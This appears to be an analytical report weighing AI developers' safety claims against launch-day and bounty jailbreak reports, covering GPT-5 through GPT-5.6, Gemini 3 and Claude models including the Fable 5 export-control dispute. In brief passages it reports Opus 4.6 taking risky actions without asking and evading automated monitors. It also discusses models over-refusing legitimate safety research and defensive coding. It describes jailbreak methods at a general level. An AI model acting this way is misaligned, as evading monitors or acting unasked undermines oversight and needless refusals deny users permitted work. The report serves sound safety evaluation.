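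OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 "advances the frontier on safety" includes no measure, so no test could show it to be false as worded. Many customers will have taken it to mean that GPT-5 was harder to misuse than earlier models. The reports are evidence against that reading, and SPLX's comparison is the most direct. They don't contradict OpenAI's claims about biological safeguards, because petrol bombs are a different kind of harm. Microsoft's phrase "one of the strongest" would still be true if GPT-4o were stronger, as long as most other OpenAI models were weaker.

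### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. The United Nations University (UNU) quotes Google as calling Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet". Fortune (2025) quotes Google as saying it had put the model through its "most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" so far. Google also claimed better resistance to prompt injections and better protection against use in cyberattacks.

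All of these claims compare Gemini 3 with Google's own earlier models. Google was bolder about what the model could do. In the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called it the best in the world at understanding mixed input such as text and images. Google was also giving safety testers access to Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode, before selling it to subscribers, so the public release did not include every Gemini 3 mode.

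AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul, reported that it had bypassed Gemini 3 Pro's filters in under five minutes. The claim appears in a short paragraph of a February 2026 announcement about a different model, which CIO Influence carried as *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*. AIM said only that the Gemini test took place "in recent weeks", so the lag was under three months, but its exact length is unknown. The only output AIM described was a satirical slide presentation about Gemini's failure. The slides may show that AIM had control of the model, but they aren't dangerous content, and AIM didn't report how many attempts it made or how it scored them.

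To contradict "most secure model yet", AIM would have had to attack an earlier Gemini model in the same way and find it harder to break, but it reported no such comparison. AIM's results bear even less on the claim about evaluations, which concerns how much testing Google did rather than how the model performed. They give readers who took "most secure" to mean "secure" some reason for doubt, but the evidence is limited. The announcement includes no reply from Google.

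### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, it wrote on the launch page that the model's overall safety profile was "as good as, or better than" that of every other frontier model. It also wrote that it had run "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any model". Anthropic could not easily have known that the second claim was true, because rival companies don't publish everything they test.

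Anthropic used more modest wording in the system card. It calls the evaluations "the most comprehensive we have yet attempted", which compares them only with Anthropic's own earlier ones. The card describes the overall safety profile as "very good" and the rate of misaligned behaviour as comparable to that of Anthropic's best recent models. It also compares the model with outside models in an automated audit of behaviour, but that audit scores tendencies such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse, which is a narrower subject than a "safety profile".

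Anthropic also left two of the card's findings out of the launch page's passage on safety. It wrote on the page that the model's gains in intelligence "do not come at the cost of safety". In the card, it reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking the user, and had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Anthropic judged that neither finding was serious enough to affect the release.

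The card reports that Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.64% of plain harmful requests, almost the same as the 99.69% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic considered this test nearly too easy to be useful, so it also generated a harder set of 70,000 harmful requests in English whose purpose was less obvious. Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.18% of these and Opus 4.5 to 99.28%, a small but statistically significant difference. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would give roughly 570 harmful responses per 70,000 requests, and these requests were single messages, not sustained attacks.

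AIM Intelligence announced that it had bypassed Claude Opus 4.6's safeguards "in just 30 minutes following its release on February 6". It reported that the model gave detailed instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, and smallpox virus. AIM's wording doesn't make clear whether the attack took half an hour of work or succeeded within half an hour of the launch. The time between the release and AIM's announcement is also unclear. *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026), an article on the anonymous website Intelligibberish, puts it at five days. This is weak evidence, but no better date is available.

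If AIM's account is accurate, the failure is much more serious than a recipe for a petrol bomb. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which has stricter protections. The measures Anthropic lists against chemical and biological weapons under that standard include real-time classifiers and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. An outsider who got past all of these in half an hour would have found an important weakness. But CIO Influence does not report whether AIM faced the classifiers, which product it used or how many attempts it made. It also names no weapons expert who checked the answers and includes no reply from Anthropic.

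AIM's explanation for its success partly misreads the card. AIM argued that a fall in the refusal rate for AI safety research queries, from about 60% to 14%, had created a "near-universal jailbreak vector". The figures are correct, but they come from a test of requests for help with legitimate safety research, usually coding, which earlier Claude models had wrongly refused. Britain's AI Security Institute had run into such refusals in its own work, and Anthropic set out to reduce them. The drop reflects that effort, and refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed over the same period.

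AIM could still be right that the repair opened a gap, since a model that trusts researchers more may also be easier to deceive. A simple test would be to check whether the same attack fails on Opus 4.5, but AIM didn't report one. It named only sarin, smallpox and anthrax as topics on which the jailbreak worked, which is limited support for calling it "near-universal".

AIM's report also doesn't contradict Anthropic's sentence about other frontier models. The only rival AIM mentioned was Gemini 3 Pro, which it had broken in under five minutes, compared with 30 minutes for Opus 4.6. Such timings are limited evidence, but they favour Anthropic. The rates in the card also stand, because a few successful attacks can't disprove a figure of 99%. Many readers may have assumed, though Anthropic did not write it, that a model with such a safety profile would not explain how to make a nerve agent to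 someone who had spent half an hour trying to break it. AIM's report contradicts that assumption.

### How far to trust a launch-day jailbreak report

Most of the companies behind these reports sell protection against the failures they describe. SPLX ended its report with an invitation to book a scan, and Security Boulevard identified both SPLX and NeuralTrust as security vendors. A new model gets the most press attention in its first days, so vendors have an incentive to publish quickly rather than wait for a larger sample. These incentives don't make the findings false. Developers also have products to sell, and SPLX published figures in which its own product lowered GPT-5's overall score.

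A more serious problem is that a few successful attacks show only that the safeguards can fail, and none of these developers had claimed otherwise. Their claims were comparative ("safer", "most secure" and "as good as, or better than"), so testing them requires running the same attacks on at least two models. Wang and colleagues and SPLX did this, but NeuralTrust, Tenable and AIM reported no comparison.

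Jailbreak times are also hard to compare unless the requests involve the same kind of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes jailbreaking one model in about five hours on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, and in about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Developers put their strongest safeguards around the few subjects they fear most, so a petrol-bomb recipe obtained in an afternoon is weak evidence about those safeguards. The talk also makes AIM's half-hour jailbreak harder to judge. AIM may have found an unusually good attack, the answers may have been less complete than it believed, or Anthropic's classifiers may not have been designed to block its requests.

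Outsiders can't settle this from the reports because the testers withheld the dangerous details. NeuralTrust wrote that it did so deliberately. Withholding them is responsible, but it means someone else has to confirm the results. Nearly all the researchers whose image defences Tramèr and colleagues broke confirmed the breaks, but none of the launch-day reports included such confirmation.

An AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) logged the NeuralTrust jailbreak within days, but its entry adds no evidence to NeuralTrust's own report. The entry, *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), is a summary marked as AI-generated, with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's views. The Tenable result does add evidence, since a separate company obtained the same kind of answer from the same model within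 the same day. That result, and the fact that OpenAI disputed neither company's report, make it likely that GPT-5 could be jailbroken for this purpose at launch.

Better-designed attacks on commercial models are possible, though they take longer than a day. Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested two later Claude models with 7,826 different harmful requests in ten categories. Franco made hundreds of thousands of attempts using four families of jailbreak techniques, and a panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success before it counted. Franco concluded that even the most-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Vendors also acknowledge that safeguards can fail, but Franco specifies the effort and scoring method behind the finding, so readers can compare it with later tests.

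## Claims that no universal jailbreak was found, February 2025 to July 2026

In February 2025, Anthropic began reporting how many hours people had spent attacking some of its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Such a claim is easier to check than "safer" or "most secure" because the developer states how much effort the attackers made and what counted as success. But it covers only the attackers who took part. Other testers kept finding universal jailbreaks in well-protected models, often within hours, and by 2026 OpenAI was reporting some of those results in its system cards.

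xAI did not adopt the new wording in its April 2026 card for Grok 4.20, writing instead that the model "refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under adversarial attack". It reported violation rates of 2% or less in chat, but 30% on a test of harmful tasks for agents.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers test

Anthropic published its first claim of this kind on 3 February, in its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave the details in a paper of the same name. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow or block. The rules might allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful examples, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer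 as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, so one lucky answer is of little use to a novice, who also can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A universal jailbreak reliably gets detailed, correct answers to nearly every question, which has the same effect as removing the safeguards.

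Anthropic ran a bug bounty to look for such a technique. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics and experienced red teamers, and estimated that 183 were active. Over two months, they tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype of the classifiers, answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It also paid for partial successes and spent $95,000 in all.

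Sharma and colleagues estimated the participants' time from usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in Anthropic's claim is near the low end of that interval, although the researchers warned that relying on self-reported hours might have inflated the estimate.

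The researchers scored each answer against answers from a version of the model without safeguards, and an answer earned a reward if it scored at least half as high. None of the participants' 113 reports met this threshold on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the version without safeguards gave, no report answered more than five.

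The finding that there was no universal jailbreak depends on the researchers' threshold for success. Sharma and colleagues write in their abstract that nobody found a technique that extracted a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's "across most target queries". This is true, because the best result covered only five of the ten queries. However, nine reports would have qualified as universal jailbreaks if the threshold had been half the detail on most of the queries. Sharma and colleagues argued that the most successful participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and that many of their answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

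One other report appeared to contain answers to everything. The researchers traced it to a fault that let participants receive a little more text after a classifier had flagged the answer, and they did not count it. Excluding it was reasonable for judging the classifiers, but an attacker would still have benefited from the fault.

### The prototype and the updated version

The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and was expensive to run. Anthropic's updated version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

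The bounty participants never attacked the updated version, which was practical to use. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the same model had no classifiers. So Anthropic had not shown that any single system was both practical and able to withstand thousands of hours of human attack, as the earlier version had.

At the top of its post, Anthropic wrote that the updated version "achieved similar robustness on synthetic evaluations". Further down, it wrote that it had improved the system "to achieve a similar level of robustness", without mentioning that the evidence came from synthetic evaluations. A reader who remembered only the second sentence could easily believe that the bounty result applied to both versions.

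VentureBeat shortened the claim further in *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, which took its headline figure from the automated test. The 95% is a share of the generated attempts, so it doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If each try had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker with 50 tries would get through at least once about 89% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a persistent attacker can still do much better than the headline suggests. A single success would not be a universal jailbreak.

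The bounty result is good evidence that these participants would find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average in this prototype. At a rate of one per 1,000 hours, they would have had about a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The result is little evidence of how long a more skilled attacker would need. Anthropic did not claim otherwise, and warned in the post that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak".

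### The public demonstration

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers. The demonstration ran until 10 February and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days after it opened, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

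Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced the first success and added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. Four days later, Anthropic confirmed that one of the four entrants had found one. It judged another entrant's technique borderline because the entrant had to change it for some questions, and it needed part of the answer to the last one. Neither of the other two used a technique general enough to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

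| | Bounty | Automated test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype | Updated version | A version limited to chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 generated attempts | 339 participants |
| Estimated human effort | 4,720 hours | None | 3,700 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attempts succeeded | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |

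The confirmed universal jailbreak came ten days after the claim. It is consistent with the claim as worded, because Anthropic had described a completed search of a different system with different questions. But it contradicts the inference that such classifiers had no universal jailbreak, or that finding one would take far more than a few thousand hours of public effort.

Anthropic pointed out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a commercial product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and closed any gaps it found. Both points are fair, but the bounty participants had also received feedback on which of their answers counted,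 and most could try once more.

Almost a year later, in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic wrote that the first classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks. Anthropic referred to a bug bounty in which participants had found one. That description fits the public demonstration rather than the original bounty, in which participants had found none.

### A second search claim

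In January 2026, Anthropic published a stronger version of the claim in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), which describes further bounty testing of the earlier design and three newer ones. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that got answers this detailed to all eight.

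| Classifier system | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The further testing in the first row makes the 2025 claim look less reassuring. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in a system of the same basic design, after what they reported as an average of 27 hours of work. This system protected a later Claude model and blocked far less ordinary traffic than the prototype had. The results therefore show that a more usable version of the protection was easier to defeat, but not that the original search missed something.

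Anthropic reported an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming on the final system and no universal jailbreak. It also ran the system in the background on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the system flagged only 0.05% of requests. The red teamers had therefore tested a system that was practical to use, so this claim avoids the main weakness of the first one.

However, the search was smaller. Participants had found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design, or about 1.1 per 198,000. If the final system had been no better, and all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, participants would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. On its own, the null result is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also had evidence from the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, which was lowest for the final system, but that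 rate is based on a single discovery.

Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty had found several, using automated tools and "substantial effort". Anthropic could therefore have truthfully written that its bounty had found no universal jailbreak, even though others had already found some.

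In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against what the institute called "the best defended systems". Anthropic made another claim that a search had found no universal jailbreak when it released Claude Fable 5 in June.

### How quickly specialists find universal jailbreaks

UK AISI had been testing companies' safeguards for about two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

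At least some models had become harder to jailbreak. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, testing both for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Its specialists broke the first in about 10 minutes because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

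The 40-fold increase comes from only two systems, which UK AISI did not name, so it is not an industry average. UK AISI also cautioned that it measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, which doesn't show that a novice could use the answers. It expected a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack.

UK AISI's seven hours and the thousands of hours in Anthropic's claims measure different things. Anthropic added up the time of many people with varied experience, most of whom worked separately and made little progress. UK AISI counted the time its own specialists, who had years of practice, took to succeed. Specialists can also have much better access than the public. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the institute unreleased safeguard prototypes, models without guardrails and access to internal monitoring models. A company's report of a long unsuccessful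 search and a government team's report of success within hours can therefore both be accurate.

AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this testing as voluntary. It is meant to inform governments about AI risks and to help companies improve their safeguards, so companies will likely fix at least some weaknesses before the public learns about them. An attack that succeeded in an institute's tests before launch therefore does not prove that the same attack works on the released product.

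### Strong protection for some harms and weak protection for others

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreak tests, explained why company documents and social media can give such different impressions. The model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes for other harms. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the gap between the two systems in the Trends Report.

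Suppose a developer tests mostly biological requests and reports that experts needed hours to break the safeguards. On launch day, users get the model to write abusive messages within minutes and post the results. The developer's test may have been accurate, because it concerned a different harm. But a customer who read the document as a general statement about safety would feel misled, particularly if the summary didn't say that the test mostly covered biology.

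The difference is partly deliberate, because some safeguards, such as a monitoring model trained to recognise requests about biological weapons, work only on selected subjects. UK AISI noted that subjects with few innocent uses may also be easier to defend, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people. It found gaps even within a subject, where a model would answer some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

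The time needed to break a model also differs between developers, and Davies reported a range of about 30 minutes to about five hours for recent models. UK AISI attributed such gaps mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with scores on a standard science test explaining only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

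Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, since anyone who downloads one can remove its refusal training and switch off any filters. The developer can't fix the copies people already have. Davies also considered attack time a rough measure and expected attackers to develop more sophisticated methods as defences improved.

### GPT-5.5

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called "our strongest set of safeguards to date". The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop.

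OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave UK AISI for retesting had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI disclosed this too, so the public knew at launch that experts had broken an earlier configuration and that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the fix.

OpenAI wrote that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. It made a similar statement about biological misuse, where experts had got past the model's own training but a separate classifier had caught the important cases. Both statements are evidence that OpenAI fixed particular weaknesses it already knew about, but they do not report a search for new jailbreaks in the finished product. The cyber statement also did not cover the institute's attack.

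The phrase "strongest set of safeguards to date" compares GPT-5.5 only with OpenAI's earlier models, so it can be true even though the safeguards failed after six hours. But the institute's result undermines any reading of the phrase as a promise that experts would find the model hard to misuse for cyberattacks.

### GPT-5.6

Two months later, OpenAI similarly described its new model family's safeguards as "our most robust yet" in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June for a limited release. It repeated the phrase in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, when the models became generally available.

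In the July card, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model and says it aims to make them hard to find. This is a more realistic standard than having no universal jailbreaks, and outsiders can measure it.

OpenAI's automated search, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours, found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI tested the best of them on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model's success rate was 10.0% in the first internal campaign and fell to 0% after OpenAI added protections. OpenAI limited the 0% result to "this attack", so it doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

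Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all their findings before launch. But it also reported that in government testing, UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks "in all rounds thus far", often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, with no apparent loss of ability on public tests.

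OpenAI wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, a weaker claim than its statement that it had mitigated all of the private testers' findings. When it released the model, it also disclosed that UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

The institute's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A criminal would have none of these advantages and would probably need much longer to find a jailbreak. OpenAI could also suspend an account that repeatedly triggered its monitors. The findings are strong evidence that universal jailbreaks existed in the versions tested, but weaker evidence about how easily an ordinary attacker could find one after launch.

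OpenAI disclosed these results but gave them little prominence. The card opens with a list of the six most important things to know, which includes the 700,000 GPU hours and a promise to fix jailbreaks as people report them. The institute's repeated success does not appear until the detailed section on safeguards.

The evidence for "most robust yet" is mixed. OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. It also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. But the model itself resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors, and it handled the most severe biological requests slightly less reliably than GPT-5.5 (94.3% of responses were safe, compared with 95.8%). Any overall improvement must therefore have come from the safeguards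 around the model.

Those protections were also uneven. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. The biological and cyber examples differ, so the rates aren't precisely comparable, but they are consistent with the institute's success in finding cyber jailbreaks.

The institute's results don't establish whether GPT-5.6 was more robust than GPT-5.5. The institute took six hours to break GPT-5.5 and often only "hours" to break GPT-5.6, but OpenAI gave no exact times for GPT-5.6. A fair comparison would need the same testers to attack both models with the same access. Later in July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it used different testers and a different method. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview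 GPT-6 Astra* described the company's next model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol".

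## Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over what counts as a jailbreak, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it after Amazon researchers found a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Few people disputed that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do work its safeguards normally blocked, but there was disagreement about whether this was a serious failure, because older models with weaker safeguards could do the same work.

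### What Anthropic claimed at the launch

Fable 5 belongs to what Anthropic calls its Mythos class, models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April, Anthropic gave the first of these models only to a small group of cyber defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". In its launch post, Anthropic called Fable 5 a Mythos-class model "that we've made safe for general use" and said its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

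The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to flag some harmless requests, but to flag anything at all in fewer than 5% of sessions.

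Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It said outside red teams had also found none on long agentic tasks "so far", although UK AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Fable 5 complied with none of an unnamed partner's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also wrote that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making "any progress" on a set of offensive tasks, but noted under the chart that nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in that test.

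It added that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was "likely impossible". The aim was to make them slow and costly enough for Anthropic to detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

The bounty involved fewer hours of searching than the tests behind Anthropic's earlier claims, which took an estimated 4,720 and 1,736 hours. If participants needed 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, they would have had about a 37% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. UK AISI's partial success after a short test is probably more informative, given the institute's record against earlier systems. SecurityWeek reported that independent red teaming had "failed to uncover critical bypasses", which is broader than Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks on long tasks.

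Three days after the launch, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that thousands of hours of testing had shown the safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". This claim was broader than the one in the launch post, which had compared Fable 5 only with Anthropic's earlier public models and the models that one partner had tested. The statement gives no figures for other companies' models.

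### Two jailbreak reports and an export order

Soon after the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said were the model's internal instructions.

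Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic argued that Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but not past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. On this view, a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

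Later the same month, Anthropic used a broader definition. It described jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counted training the model to decline among those safeguards. If the screenshots were genuine, Pliny's technique was a jailbreak by the later definition, though perhaps a harmless one. No independent tester appears to have confirmed either Pliny's account or Anthropic's.

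Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the company about it first. Amazon's report was not public, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who founded Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explained that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got it to do closely related work and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing repairs.

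Anthropic's account of the result changed slightly. On 12 June, Anthropic said a demonstration of the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the output Moussouris described as a test script, since one way to test a repair is to try the exploit again.

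Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about another subject. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) puts the conversation on Friday. Executives from other technology companies also brought concerns to the administration, according to press reports that The Decoder summarised.

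The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A person close to the company told the Irish Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind, and noted that a US official had confirmed it.

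The two sides disagree about the hours before the order. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Two days after the order, Fortune (2026) reported the account of David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have asked for a fix without explaining the problem in writing.

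### The return and the new classifier

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases". It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

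The 99% figure covers only the technique behind the export controls. It is not an estimate of how many jailbreaks the new classifier stops in general, and Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or how much the testers varied them. The summary of *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) shortens the claim but still specifies that it concerns that technique. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The endorsement is notable because it comes from the department that had issued the order, but it is in Anthropic's words and includes no figures.

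The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", arguing that flaws remain in software whether or not an AI model may look for them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in biology, by contrast, Anthropic had cut the model's blocks on requests by about 85% by 7 August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. A June test of Fable 5's safeguards therefore covers a different system from an August test, although the model's name is the same.

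### Whether the bypass was a failure

Anthropic's best argument is that safeguards exist to stop people from getting dangerous help they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, so an attacker who bypassed Fable 5 in this way would have gained nothing. Anthropic also argued that if governments withdrew models over such findings, they would halt nearly all new releases, because every company's safeguards have similar gaps.

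Security experts largely agreed. Moussouris wrote that defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the government's response was "way out of line" with the research. Dozens of practitioners signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that the signatories pointed out that the order left out a comparable OpenAI product, and that Fable 5's safeguards had been mocked on launch day for refusing basic defensive work.

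Their support is limited evidence. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, in which case the other signatories were judging it second-hand. The letter also argued that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at hacking, whereas Anthropic's launch post said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. If the letter was right, the bypass was less dangerous, but Anthropic also had weaker reasons for restricting the model.

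Critics could answer that Anthropic had marketed Fable 5 as restricted and that the restriction had failed within days. According to Fortune, the company had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, then released one in reliance on its safeguards. Fable 5 refused a task and then did much the same task for the same people. A customer or official who had relied on that refusal would reasonably want to know what else the model could do after refusing. CyberScoop reported that the administration similarly reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

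Anthropic's comparison with other models doesn't fully resolve this. The researchers used known or planted flaws, and Anthropic's results suggest that these were fairly easy to find. The test therefore shows that this output was harmless, but not that the technique would have failed on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. A better test would have tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 using flaws that Mythos 5 had been shown to find and weaker models had not. Anthropic did not report doing this. It wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which describes only what happened in the researchers' tests.

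The government's case had a larger gap because it published no technical evidence. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, but weaker models could also produce the output in Amazon's report. The concern makes more sense if officials feared that the technique would elicit more than that output, but nobody has published evidence that it did. On the available evidence, the safeguards failed to block a task that Anthropic had meant them to block, and the failure gave attackers little or no help.

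### Which claims the reports contradicted

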